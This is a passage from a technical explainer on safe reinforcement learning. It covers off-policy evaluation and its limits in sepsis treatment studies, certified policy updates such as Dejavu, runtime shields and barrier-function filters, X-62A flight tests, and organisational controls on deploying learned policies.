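Suppose the logging policy used the short corridor on 100 of 1,000 deliveries and the new policy would use it on 40%. Trips through the short corridor get a weight of 0.4/0.1 = 4, and the others get 0.6/0.9 = 2/3. If the short trips had an average reward of 4.5 and the long ones 7, the estimate is (100 × 4 × 4.5 + 900 × ⅔ × 7)/1,000 = 6, which is the average reward the new policy would earn.

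The weakness appears in longer tasks. Suppose the new policy always takes the action that the logging policy takes 80% of the time. Each matching step has a ratio of 1/0.8 = 1.25, and over 20 steps the ratios multiply to about 87. A record that matches at every step therefore gets a weight of about 87, and any other record gets a weight of zero. Only 1.2% of records match at every step, so 1,000 records include about 12 useful ones. With 100 records, there is a 31% chance that none match. Yin and Wang (2020), in *Asymptotically Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation for Tabular Reinforcement Learning*, note that the variance of these weights can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

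Several methods reduce the variance. Per-decision importance sampling weights each reward only by the actions taken up to that point. Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records, which makes the estimate steadier but biased in small samples. For example, if only one record matches, the estimate is the outcome of that record. A third method caps large weights, which also introduces bias.

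### Models and doubly robust estimates

The alternative to importance sampling is to fit a transition model and a reward model to the data and use them to calculate the new policy's value. This estimate usually has much lower variance. But Liu, Gottesman and colleagues (2018) warn in *Representation Balancing MDPs for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* that it may stay wrong even with unlimited data, because a model that fits the logging policy's records well may fit badly in the states the new policy would reach. They add that models still often do better than importance sampling in practice. Their method gives priority to the records that match the new policy.

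A doubly robust estimate starts from the model's answer and uses importance sampling only to correct it. For a single decision, it is the average over all records of

$$\hat{V}_\pi(s) + \frac{\pi(a|s)}{\mu(a|s)}\big[r - \hat{R}(s,a)\big],$$

where $\hat{V}_\pi(s)$ is the model's value for the new policy and $\hat R(s,a)$ is its prediction for the recorded action. Take a new policy that always uses the short corridor, and a model that values this at 8.9 when the truth is 4.5. The log again contains 100 short trips in 1,000 deliveries, so each has a weight of 10. The correction is 100 × 10 × (4.5 − 8.9)/1,000 = −4.4, which brings the estimate to 4.5. If the model had been right, the corrections would have averaged zero even with the wrong weights. The method therefore needs only one of its two parts to be right. Liu and colleagues report that such estimates have sometimes been orders of magnitude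 more precise than earlier ones, but in long tasks they can still suffer from extreme weights.

When there are few enough states to list in a table, another method avoids the long products by estimating how often the new policy would visit each state and multiplying by the average reward there. Yin and Wang proved that, as the number of records grows, a version of this method becomes as accurate as any unbiased estimate can be. The method doesn't need the logging policy's probabilities, but the logs must contain every state and action that matters.

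### Hidden confounding

All these methods assume that the records include everything that influenced both the choice of action and its outcome. If any of these influences is missing, hidden confounding biases the estimate.

Suppose the floor is wet one day in four, and the probability of a fall in the short corridor is 10% on wet days and 1% on dry ones. Porters look at the floor and use the short corridor only when it is dry, but nobody records the floor's condition. In the log, 1% of short trips include a fall, so a policy that always takes the short corridor has an estimated value of 8.9. The porters earned 8.4 on average, so the new policy appears to gain 0.5 per delivery. But a robot that can't detect water would also take the short corridor on wet days, and its true average would be 6.4, a loss of 2 per delivery compared with the porters.

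Importance sampling, model-based estimates and doubly robust estimates all fail here because they treat wet and dry days as the same state. A bigger log would make the estimate more precise without correcting this error.

Doctors also notice things that databases don't record, such as how a patient looks. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* explains how this distorts comparisons. The estimate for clinicians assumes that they choose at random among the treatments recorded for a given state. If they have information about the patient that the program lacks, they are likely to get better results than the program even when their estimated value is lower.

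### The AI Clinician

Sepsis, a severe infection that leads to life-threatening organ failure, has become the main test case for these methods. Doctors treating it must repeatedly choose doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), and they have no agreed best strategy.

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care*, trained a policy on 80% of 17,083 admissions to one American teaching hospital. They summarised 48 variables in four-hour steps, covering up to 72 hours per patient, and grouped these summaries into 750 states. The policy chose among five dose levels for each of two treatments, giving 25 actions. They rewarded survival for 90 days and penalised death. They counted the transitions between states, solved the resulting MDP, and repeated this 500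 times with different groupings of the data. They kept the policy whose value, estimated by weighted importance sampling, had the highest lower confidence bound.

The policy's estimated value was 84.5 on 79,073 admissions to 128 other intensive care units, compared with 56.9 for the clinicians, on a scale from −100 to 100. The policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the clinicians gave, and would have given vasopressors 30% of the time, compared with 17% in the records. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones and rose as the gap grew.

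That last result is weak evidence that the recommendations save lives. Very ill patients tend to receive larger and more variable doses, so they could have both bigger gaps and higher mortality even if the recommendations were useless.

In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter and colleagues (2019) criticised the evaluation. When they tried to reproduce it, a policy of giving no drugs usually scored higher than the clinicians. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) explains how this can happen. Doctors almost never withhold treatment from critically ill patients, so a no-treatment policy matches almost none of their records, and its score leaves out most of the deaths.

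For example, suppose 200 of 1,000 patients are critically ill. All of them receive drugs, and 100 die. Half of the other 800 receive drugs, and 2% of each half die. Only the records of the 400 untreated patients match a no-drug policy, so weighted importance sampling estimates its mortality at 2%, compared with 11.6% under the doctors' treatment. But the no-drug policy might kill most of the critically ill patients.

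In their reply, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), Komorowski and colleagues agreed that the no-drug estimate covers only the healthiest patients. They argued that their policy doesn't have this problem, because it gives more vasopressor than the doctors did. They had also removed rare actions from its choices. In 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of recorded decisions matched the recommended one. They pointed out that Jeter and colleagues had used a model of their own and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both treatments.

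The reply shows that the policy is very different from giving no drugs, but not which patients have the most weight in its estimate. In 237 states, at most 5% of decisions matched the recommendation, so if the policy always chooses the recommended dose, each match there has a ratio of at least 20. The average record has about 14 steps. If doctors had independently chosen the recommended dose half the time at every step, only one record in 16,384 would match throughout, or about five of the 79,073. Matches probably cluster in certain patients, so more than five records would count, but those patients may be unusual. Reporting how the weight is spread over patients would answer the question more directly.

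Komorowski and colleagues also tested their transition model by simulating 2.5 million patients under the doctors' policy. The model predicted a mortality of 22.47%, compared with 22.5% in the data. This shows that the model reproduces overall mortality under the doctors' policy, but the AI policy would visit different states and take different actions.

Q-learning may also overrate rare actions. *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) recounts a 2019 argument that it may recommend dangerous treatments for the sickest patients, because the usual treatments have consistently low values in this group, while rarer ones may have high but noisy estimates. Removing very rare actions reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it.

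### Later sepsis studies

*Optimizing Medical Treatment for Sepsis in Intensive Care* (2020) evaluated AI Clinician II, a successor to the original AI Clinician, with three estimators, including a doubly robust one. All three rated the new policy above both the doctors and the original AI Clinician. But the paper capped each patient's importance ratio at 10 billion, which is high enough to let one patient outweigh all the others.

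Many later studies report large gains. *Beyond Prediction* (2025), a review of reinforcement learning in healthcare, lists one policy with a survival rate of 97.81%. Yan and colleagues report that their policy reduces estimated mortality by 78%. In the AI Clinician's first dataset, a reduction of that size would lower 90-day mortality from 18.9% to about 4%. The 2018 AI Clinician paper says that all attempts to develop new treatments in the previous 10 to 15 years had failed to reduce sepsis mortality. A gain this large from adjusting existing treatments is therefore more likely to come from errors in the estimate than from better care.

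Step length is also hard to choose. Komorowski and colleagues admit that four hours is coarse, and *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025) examines alternatives. Shorter steps let a policy react faster but make importance sampling harder. With a ratio of 1.25 per step, 72 hours of matching decisions have a weight of about 55 with four-hour steps and about 9.5 million with one-hour steps.

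Research in 2026 introduced new kinds of policy and new ways to check them. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) applies offline methods to language models that recommend treatment. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) applies formal verification to treatment policies. A formal proof can rule out some mistakes in a policy, but it holds for patients only to the extent that the model used in the proof describes them accurately.

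### What records can establish

Retrospective data can show where a policy disagrees with doctors and whether enough patients received the treatment it recommends. They can also reveal that a policy does badly in situations the data cover well, and help researchers choose which policies to test in a trial. A sensitivity analysis can show how much hidden confounding would reverse a result. For example, in the porters' log, the short corridor is no longer the robot's better choice if the floor is wet on more than 19% of days. Someone who knows the building can judge whether that is plausible.

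Records can't show the results of treatments that nobody gave, or rule out hidden confounding. They also can't show how doctors will respond to advice, a problem that *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) studies in part. The timing of information also matters. According to the 2018 paper, the AI Clinician used some laboratory values before doctors could have seen them.

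Answering these questions requires prospective trials, which apply a policy to new patients and record what happens. Komorowski and colleagues called for such trials in 2018, and in 2019 they described their system as "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) notes that newer sepsis policies also rely on off-policy evaluation, so there are no reliable benchmarks for comparing them.

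Small trials have taken place in other diseases. *Insulin4RL* (2026), a dataset for learning insulin doses in intensive care, cites a proof-of-concept trial that Wang and colleagues published in 2023, in which 16 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes received insulin doses recommended by a learned policy. Their average blood glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L, with no severe episodes of low blood sugar. The trial had no comparison group, so it shows that the approach is feasible but not that it works better than ordinary care.

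### High-confidence policy improvement

Off-policy evaluation is much more reliable when the baseline policy is a program. Engineers know the probability of each of its actions and can record every input it uses, so there is no hidden confounding of its choices. The baseline policy must also sometimes take the actions that the new policy prefers.

High-confidence policy improvement (HCPI), which Thomas and colleagues introduced in 2015, uses recorded data to decide whether to replace a baseline policy. It uses part of the data to propose a candidate policy and the rest to test it. The candidate replaces the baseline only if a confidence bound on its performance exceeds a threshold.

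HCPI has two main limitations. It fixes the amount of test data in advance, and its guarantee covers one test at a time. If each unsafe policy has a 7.5% chance of passing its test, there is a 54% chance that at least one of ten unsafe policies will pass when the tests are independent.

### Dejavu

Tangri and Calliess designed Dejavu to cover an unlimited series of updates with one guarantee. It assumes a baseline policy already in use and a limit on the expected safety cost, as in a constrained MDP. It works as follows:

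1. Train a candidate in a simulator, with a penalty for moving far from the baseline.
2. Freeze the candidate, so that nothing in the test data can influence it.
3. Run only the baseline in the real environment and record what happens.
4. Use per-decision importance sampling to estimate the candidate's safety cost from those records.
5. Promote the candidate if an upper confidence bound on its cost is within the limit. Otherwise, collect more data or refuse it.
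6. After a promotion, the candidate becomes the new baseline and data collection starts again. After a refusal, keep the baseline and its data and test another candidate.

The confidence bound comes from a betting argument. The test starts with a capital of 1 and bets that the candidate's average cost is below the limit. Let $m$ be the limit and $Y$ the weighted cost of one record, both scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Each record multiplies the capital by $1 + \lambda(m - Y)$, where $\lambda$ is the size of the bet. If the average cost is at or above the limit, the capital doesn't grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$.

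For example, let $m = 0.1$, $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 5\%$. A record with no cost multiplies the capital by 1.05, and a record with the highest possible cost multiplies it by 0.55. The candidate passes when the capital reaches 20, which takes 62 records if none has a cost. Because the guarantee holds for any number of records, engineers can check after every batch and stop as soon as the candidate passes. With an ordinary confidence interval, repeated checks would increase the chance of a false pass.

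### One error budget for all updates

In the experiments, Tangri and Calliess allowed a 10% chance that at least one deployed policy would be unsafe. They reserved 2.5% for the first baseline and 7.5% for all later updates. The first baseline's tests got half of the 7.5%, the second's a sixth, the third's a twelfth, and so on. These fractions add up to 1, so the total never exceeds 7.5%, however many updates there are.

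Tests under the same baseline share data, so Dejavu fixes how they will divide their part of the error budget before collecting that data. When a candidate passes, the allowance for its test moves to the first test under the new baseline. This doesn't increase the total risk, because if the candidate was safe, the error that the allowance covered did not occur, and if it was unsafe, the guarantee has already failed and another error doesn't add to the probability of failure.

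A poor simulator doesn't weaken the guarantee, because the test uses only real data. But a simulator that is too optimistic tends to produce candidates close to the limit or over it, and these either need more data to pass or never pass.

### Results and assumptions

Tangri and Calliess compared Dejavu with three other methods on simulated tasks: running with a speed limit, reaching a goal among hazards and crossing a frozen lake. They used one simulator for training, which they deliberately made too optimistic, and another as the real environment. They ran each method 20 times on each task.

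Dejavu stayed within its error budget on all three tasks and earned more reward than the other two safe methods, HCPI and SPiDR. HCPI barely improved on its first policy. SPiDR, which penalises disagreement between simulators, used no real data for training, but the researchers had to tune its penalty on trial runs in each target environment. Constrained policy optimisation learned directly in the target environment and earned the most reward, but it often deployed policies that broke the limit.

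Twenty runs are too few to confirm a 10% error rate precisely. A method that failed in 20% of runs would have about a one-in-five chance of showing two failures or fewer. Dejavu also needed 9.57 million steps of data on average for the running task. At ten actions a second, that is about 11 days of continuous operation, though all of the data comes from a policy already in use.

Dejavu caps each cumulative importance weight at about 2.7, and the least secure assumption in its proof is that no weight ever exceeds this cap. Suppose the baseline takes the short corridor on 10% of deliveries, a candidate would take it on 40%, and 5% of trips through it end in a fall. The correct weight for a short trip is 4, and the candidate would cause falls on 2% of deliveries. With the cap, the estimate is only 1.4%, which makes the candidate look safer than it is. The weight would stay within the cap if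 the candidate took the short corridor on at most 27% of deliveries. Dejavu therefore works best with a series of small policy changes.

If the cap never applied, the average weight would be exactly 1. In the experiments, it was 0.80 on the running task, 0.92 on the goal task and 0.98 on the lake, so the assumption didn't hold exactly. Tangri and Calliess give a formula for the largest error this could cause. If the average weight were the same at every step, this maximum would be about 20 on the running task, where the cost limit is 5. The real error is probably far smaller, because the formula assumes that all the missing weight belongs to steps with the highest cost. Direct measurements of the deployed policies showed that Dejavu was safe on these tasks, and they are stronger evidence of its safety there than the theorem is.

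Capping the weight of each step separately, as some other methods do, would be worse. With a cap of 1 per step, the estimate can't include any of the extra cost that the candidate adds to the baseline's. Tangri and Calliess decided against a doubly robust estimate. It might reduce the variance, but its possible values span a wider range, so every test would need more data when that range is the main obstacle.

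Dejavu also assumes that episodes are independent and that the real environment doesn't change, so drift after a promotion would invalidate the certificate.

### Testing the candidate's own runs

In *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, Prashant and Easwaran (2026) run the trained policy itself many times, count how often it breaks a safety constraint, and calculate lower and upper bounds on the probability of a violation. They also use the runs to mark out two regions of states, one by a strict standard of safety and one by a looser standard. Safety is in doubt in the states between the two, so they train the policy further on situations that lead there.

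With 1,000 runs, the initial bounds on the probability of a violation were 11% to 41% for a simulated four-legged robot and 21% to 48% for balancing a pole on a cart. After the extra training, they narrowed to 9% to 18% for the robot and 10% to 15% for the pole. After the same amount of ordinary extra training, they were 20% to 45% for the robot and 21% to 43% for the pole.

This test doesn't use importance weights, so it can assess a policy very different from the baseline. It also bounds the probability of a violation, while Dejavu bounds only the average cost. But someone has to run the untested policy to get the data, either in a simulator that may be inaccurate or on a real system where it could do harm.

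## Runtime checks on a learned policy's actions

A policy that has passed its tests can still choose a dangerous action in a situation the tests didn't include. A runtime check examines each action just before it takes effect. The best-known kind is a shield, which blocks or replaces any action that could break a safety constraint.

Suppose a policy commands the delivery robot to speed up towards the stairs. A penalty for falling or a limit on average cost during training can't stop the robot at that point, because both only influenced what the policy learned. An alarm would alert someone, but perhaps too late. A shield would override the command and brake the robot.

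*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to connect a shield to a learner. A pre-shield gives the learner a list of allowed actions. A post-shield lets the learner choose freely and replaces unsafe choices. Post-shields are easier to add, but they can mislead the learner. If the learner chooses to speed up, the shield brakes instead and the robot arrives safely, the learner has to credit the reward to braking, or it will learn that speeding up was a good choice.

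### Computing which actions are safe

The designer states the safety property, such as "the robot never goes over the edge", and then models the movements that affect it. Suppose the floor is divided into cells. At each step, the robot raises or lowers its speed by one cell per step, or keeps it the same, and then moves at the resulting speed until the next step.

A robot can be doomed well before it falls. At a speed of 3 and a distance of 2 cells from the edge, the best it can do is slow to 2, which takes it to the edge, and then to 1, which takes it over. A shield has to keep the robot out of such states, and it finds them by working backwards:

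1. Mark every state that breaks the property.
2. Mark every state in which each available action could lead to a marked state.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing new.
4. In each unmarked state, allow only the actions that can't lead to a marked state.

At a speed of 3 and a distance of 5 cells, keeping the same speed would put the robot in the doomed state above, so the shield allows only braking. At 6 cells, it also lets the robot keep its speed.

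When an action's outcome depends on chance, this kind of shield assumes the worst possible outcome. If a wet patch could carry a moving robot one cell further at any step, the shield assumes that it always will. Under that assumption, a robot moving at a speed of 3 needs 5 cells to stop instead of 3.

The model can leave out anything irrelevant to safety, such as the robot's destination. Könighofer and colleagues report that current methods can handle billions of states, but that real applications may need far more.

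In one demonstration, a simulated drone delivers packages while a second drone tries to hit it. The shielded learner never crashed and learned the task in a fraction of the time. The unshielded learner eventually earned a similar reward, but only after many collisions.

### Allowing a small risk

A shield that allows no risk would keep the robot out of the short corridor unless a fall there were impossible. A probabilistic shield instead sets a limit, such as a 2% risk of a fall per delivery. For each action, it calculates the risk of a fall over a fixed number of steps, assuming the robot takes that action and then acts as safely as possible. It allows the action if that risk is within the limit.

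This rule can let the total risk exceed the limit. Suppose a delivery route has three shortcuts, each of which carries a 1.5% risk of a fall and can be avoided by a safe detour. At each one, the robot could take the shortcut and then use only detours, so the shield allows the shortcut. A robot that takes all three has a 4.4% risk of falling, more than twice the limit.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) closes this loophole with a risk budget. The robot starts with a budget of 2%, and taking the first shortcut leaves it with about 0.5%. It may then take the second shortcut only with a probability of about one third.

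A shield that allows a little risk can work better than one that allows none. In another demonstration by Könighofer and colleagues, wind could blow a delivery drone into buildings. Shields with risk limits of 3% and 5% let the drone fly between the buildings, slightly farther from the walls. The drone learned faster and earned more reward with these shields than with no shield or with a limit of zero, which forced it to fly around the buildings.

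### Control barrier functions

Robots move continuously, so it is often impractical to list their states. A control barrier function $h$ gives each state a safety margin that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, use the rule

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h,$$

which lets the margin shrink only in proportion to its size, at a rate set by $\alpha$. If the rule always holds, a robot that starts in the safe region stays there.

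Suppose $h$ is the distance to the stairs and $\alpha$ is 0.5 per second. The robot may approach at up to 2 m/s from 4 metres away, but only at up to 0.5 m/s from 1 metre. If the policy outputs 2 m/s towards the stairs at 1 metre, a safety filter substitutes the closest velocity that satisfies the rule. It reduces the speed towards the stairs to 0.5 m/s and does not change any sideways movement.

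The example assumes that the robot can change speed instantly. At 6 metres the rule allows 3 m/s, but a robot that brakes at 0.5 m/s² needs 9 metres to stop from that speed. A valid barrier function must account for braking limits, which is hard for complicated machines.

### Handing control to a simpler controller

One way around this difficulty is to check whether a known safe manoeuvre would still work. In the Simplex architecture, a complex policy normally controls the system, and a monitor checks each action before it is carried out. If the action would leave a simple backup controller unable to keep the system safe, the backup takes over. Engineers have to verify only the backup and the monitor, which are much simpler than a neural network.

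The handover doesn't have to be abrupt. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, predict the path the system would follow under the backup controller and take $h$ to be the smallest safety margin along it. They then mix the two commands:

$$u = (1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{policy}} + \lambda\,u_{\text{backup}}, \qquad \lambda = e^{-\beta \max(0,h)}.$$

With $\beta = 1$, the backup contributes 5% of the command at a margin of 3, 61% at a margin of 0.5, and 100% at a margin of zero.

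If nobody can write a backup controller by hand, a program can learn one. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) trains one policy to earn reward and another only to avoid harm. The second takes over whenever the first proposes an action that is too risky. If the transition probabilities are known, the safety guarantee holds from the first step of training. If the program has to estimate them, the guarantee requires about $10^{10}$ visits to every state and action for a problem with 100 states, a horizon of 100 steps and a tolerance of 1%, ignoring constants and logarithms. The experiments used far less data and still met the safety target in almost all cases, with most of the exceptions in the larger problems.

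### The shield needs its own model

A shield is a planner with a transition model, so it can fail in the same ways as any other model. If the model wrongly classifies a state as harmless, the shield won't keep the robot out of it.

Suppose the limit is a 2% risk of a fall, and the robot has fallen twice in 200 trips through the short corridor. The estimated risk is 1%, so a shield that uses the estimate allows the corridor. But if the true risk were 3%, the robot would still have a 6% chance of falling no more than twice in 200 trips. The upper 95% confidence bound is about 3.1%, so a shield that uses the bound blocks the corridor. With 10 falls in 1,000 trips, the estimate is still 1%, but the bound drops to about 1.7%, so the second shield allows the corridor too.

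If the true probability is 1%, the closure reduces reward by 1.9 per delivery. The 800 extra trips would cause about eight falls, and the shielded robot can't make them itself.

Robust shielding, a method by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, estimates a range for every transition probability that affects safety and treats the result as a robust Markov decision process. The shield allows a policy only if its risk stays within the allowed limit under the worst values in those ranges. The researchers prove that every policy the shield allows is safe if the ranges contain the true probabilities. For finite problems, they also prove that the shield can allow every policy that is safe throughout the ranges.

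Being confident about many ranges at once requires making each range wider. If the model has 10,000 transitions and the designer wants 95% confidence in all their ranges together, the upper bound on the probability of a fall, given 10 falls in 1,000 trips, rises from 1.7% to over 3%, and the check blocks the corridor again. No number of trips can prove that an outcome is impossible, so the designer has to supply a list of possible outcomes or a minimum probability for each.

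The team tested the method on two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world and Pacman, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state and action. Robust shields met the safety requirement, and their reward rose with more data. Shields built on simple estimates often earned high rewards, but they frequently broke the requirement when the number of samples was small or moderate. In a slippery version of Pacman, small samples gave such wide ranges that no robust shield existed. The safety rates are rough because each evaluation used 15 episodes and the researchers repeated the training only three times.

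### Updating the shield during learning

The samples for those shields came from a simulator, where falls are free. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, study a learner that has to collect its data by acting. It knows which outcomes are possible, but not how likely they are. Their algorithm combines learning with regular updates of the shield:

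1. Build a first shield with no data.
2. Run Q-learning under the shield and count the transitions.
3. After every 1,000 episodes, recalculate the probability ranges and the shield.
4. On 5% of steps, take a random action, even if the shield forbids it.

The last step deliberately gives up some safety. A cautious shield can't distinguish untried actions from those known to be dangerous, so without these exceptions it may block a safe route forever. When the shield also applied to the random actions, the learner missed better routes in two of the five test environments.

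In one environment, the learner chose between a safe road and a more rewarding one with a risk at every step. Without a shield, the final policy earned a reward of 9.57 and was unsafe in 40.1% of episodes, even though the reward included a penalty for safety violations. With the adaptive shield, it earned 5.12 and was never unsafe.

Another environment rewarded the learner for visiting checkpoints near a gravity well. Without a shield, the policy's reward was 30.35, but it was unsafe in 99.2% of episodes. A shield given the true probabilities reduced this to 4.5%, with a reward of 19.86. The adaptive shield was about as safe, at 3.9%, but having to learn the probabilities lowered the reward by another 11.6, to 8.27.

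The shield also has to look far enough ahead. When it looked 75 steps ahead or fewer on the two-road task, it let the learner take the risky road, and 40.1% of episodes were again unsafe. When it looked 100 steps ahead or more, no episodes were unsafe.

The adaptive shield did less well in a simulation of two aircraft on crossing paths. The final policy was unsafe in 8.3% of episodes, above the shield's 5% risk limit. The learner had found an imperfect route early and collected most of its data there. That made the route look safer than less familiar alternatives, so the shield kept the learner on it.

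### Checking that reality still fits the model

A shield can also test its model while it runs. Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, call their version Justified Speculative Control. They first give a computer-checked proof that a set of actions is safe if the physics follows certain equations. While the learner runs, a controller monitor checks whether each action belongs to the proven set, and a model monitor checks whether the last movement agreed with the equations.

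While the observed movements match the model's equations, the learner may choose only actions proven safe. After a mismatch, it may choose any action, because the proof no longer applies. This may be risky, but restricting the learner to actions proven safe under false equations could also be dangerous. Stopping might be better for a slow robot, but a car that stops in traffic might cause a crash.

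Fulton and Platzer tested the method on a simulated car that follows another. They trained a policy for 100,000 steps and ran it from 12,848 starting positions. Ordinary Q-learning crashed from 10,492 of them. The monitored learner never crashed, as the proof guaranteed, but it fell too far behind from 12,375 positions and followed properly from only 473, compared with 72 for ordinary Q-learning.

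They then added random jumps in position, which the equations didn't include, on 5% of steps. The monitored policy crashed from 5 starting positions and the ordinary one from 10,561. The model monitor can detect a jump only after it has happened, so it can't prevent a crash that the jump causes directly. Rewarding the learner for returning to conditions that the equations describe helped with larger disturbances. When jumps happened on half of the steps, it reduced crashes from 41 to 34.

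### Training with a filter and removing it

Yang and colleagues use a barrier-function filter during training and then run the policy without it. The filter corrects unsafe actions in the simulator, and an extra reward term penalises the policy for needing correction. They aim to train a policy that proposes safe actions without the filter.

They tested this on a simple navigation task with 1,000 random layouts. A run succeeded if the program reached the goal without hitting anything.

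| Training | Success with the filter on | Success with the filter off |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and reward term | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Reward term only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

A policy trained with only the filter came to depend on it. The reward term prevented this and accounts for nearly all of the success without a filter. The full method succeeded 92.7% of the time and the reward term alone 91.9%, a difference that could easily be chance. The full method's advantage was clearer when the researchers added random disturbances to the movements (91.7% against 87.6%). The filter also prevented collisions during training.

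Yang and colleagues then transferred policies to a Unitree G1 humanoid robot without the runtime filter, because the robot's noisy estimate of its own position makes such a filter unreliable. The robot avoided obstacles even when its commands would have taken it into them, and it climbed stairs 30 cm high, on which a policy trained without the method stumbled. However, a policy without a filter has no runtime guarantee, and in the navigation task, removing the filter raised the failure rate from 1% to 7.3%.

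### Objections to shields

Lost reward alone doesn't prove that a shield is too cautious, though the criticism is fair for many shields. On the two-road task, the shield gave up reward to avoid a 40% risk, which is what a safety limit is for. On the gravity task, much of the loss came from poor estimates, and better data could recover it.

A shield also enforces only the properties its designers specify. For example, a shield that only prevents falls would let the robot run into a person. Designers can add more properties, including some that keep the task possible, such as always keeping enough battery charge to reach the customer. Because these properties are separate from the reward, other people can review them without understanding the policy.

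Bad sensing is harder to fix, because a shield that keeps a robot out of every state the model labels a collision can still let it hit a glass door that its camera doesn't recognise. Researchers have built shields that allow only actions that are safe in every state consistent with the observations. If the robot can't detect water and has a 10% chance of falling on a wet floor, such a shield with a 2% limit on that chance would close the short corridor every day, even when the floor is dry.

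Sometimes no safe action is left, for example after someone pushes the robot towards the stairs. The shield's guarantee has already failed, and the designer needs a fallback, such as braking or choosing the least risky action. Brorholt and colleagues allow any action whose risk is within one percentage point of the lowest available. A person with the authority to stop the system can help if there is enough time. An aircraft can't stop in midair, so its fallback has to keep it flying.

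### Flight tests on the X-62A

The US Air Force tests new flight controllers on the X-62A VISTA, a modified two-seat F-16 fighter. The jet has carried learned policies in a programme run with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the policies learned air combat in "billions" of simulations. An early group won all five of its simulated fights against human pilots. But Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) reports that these policies had not yet learned to follow safety rules, including the limits that keep a pilot from breaking the jet.

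Flights with learned policies began in December 2022. DARPA (2023) reported no major problems but some differences from the simulations. After 21 flights without dogfights, the X-62A flew against a crewed F-16 for two weeks in September 2023.

The aircraft had two layers of protection that didn't depend on the policies. The Air Current describes a system of "safety trips", first proven in the late 1990s, that monitors more than 200 limits. Safety pilots on board could also disconnect the AI, and Edwards Air Force Base says they never had to during the dogfights. This is encouraging evidence for the whole arrangement but weaker evidence for the policies, because the pilots' record can't show how the aircraft would have flown without the automatic limits.

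Singletary and colleagues tested their blended controller on the same aircraft in September 2024, with a human pilot in place of a learned policy. The pilot tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force. The backup manoeuvre was a level 180-degree turn. Over five flights and 14 tests, the aircraft stayed within its altitude limits and out of the forbidden airspace.

The aircraft exceeded the 4 g limit by fractions of a g because the controller limited only the commanded force, and its simple model of the aircraft's response left out the overshoot. The aircraft also bobbed near the altitude floor while the pilot pushed against it, and the controller sometimes intervened earlier than necessary. Singletary and colleagues could have reduced the bobbing by taking more control from the pilot, but they prioritized the pilot's authority.

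An earlier paper, *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024), combined barrier functions with a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, but only in a simulation of the X-62A.

The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026) reports further tests on the real aircraft, with more than 100 test points for learned policies that evade missiles. Lockheed's engineers corrected code and loaded it into the aircraft within hours. Flights made before a policy changed are only partial evidence of how it will behave afterward, so it is useful to have limits that stay the same when the policy changes.

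## Controls inside the organisation that deploys the policy

A shield can enforce a 2% limit on falls, but someone has to choose that limit, judge whether the shield's model is accurate enough and decide when to take the robot out of service. The shield is a technical guardrail, which limits the policy's actions directly. A governance guardrail is a rule about people's decisions, such as who may put a policy into use, what evidence they need and who can stop it.

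Each kind of control depends on the other. A building manager's authority to stop the robot is useless if the robot has no off switch, and a switch is of little use if the night staff don't know they may use it. The engineers who trained a policy usually know most about it, but they also want to see it in use, so an organisation might let them propose a release and require someone else to judge the evidence and approve it.

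### Matching controls to gaps

Each gap in the models needs its own control. For the delivery robot, the controls might look like this:

| Gap | Control | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The simulator is accurate only in some conditions | A declared operating range | Dry floors, no ramps, speeds up to 1.5 m/s |
| The reward leaves out part of the goal | Review by the people affected | Staff along the short corridor comment before and after release |
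| The real system drifts | Monitoring and planned experiments | Counts of falls and wheel slip, plus occasional test trips with a net below the stairs |
| An update changes the policy | Versioning, approval and rollback | Numbered versions, a named approver and the previous version ready to load |

An operating range is useful only if someone notices when the robot leaves it. A robot without a water sensor can't detect a wet floor, but the cleaners can, so the organisation could have them switch the robot to the long corridor before they mop.

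The people who work along the short corridor know things that the reward and the delivery records omit, such as how much the robot disturbs them. Staff also need a way to complain after the release, because it is hard to predict how annoying a robot will be.

Monitoring needs a threshold and an agreed response. Suppose the probability of a fall rises from 1% to 5%, and the rule is to close the short corridor after any block of 50 trips with three or more falls. At the old rate, about 1.4% of blocks would trigger the rule by chance. At the new rate, 46% would, so the robot would make about 109 more trips on average, with five or six falls, before the corridor closed. A rise in wheel slip might give an earlier warning. If the robot never uses the short corridor, only a planned experiment is likely to reveal a change there.

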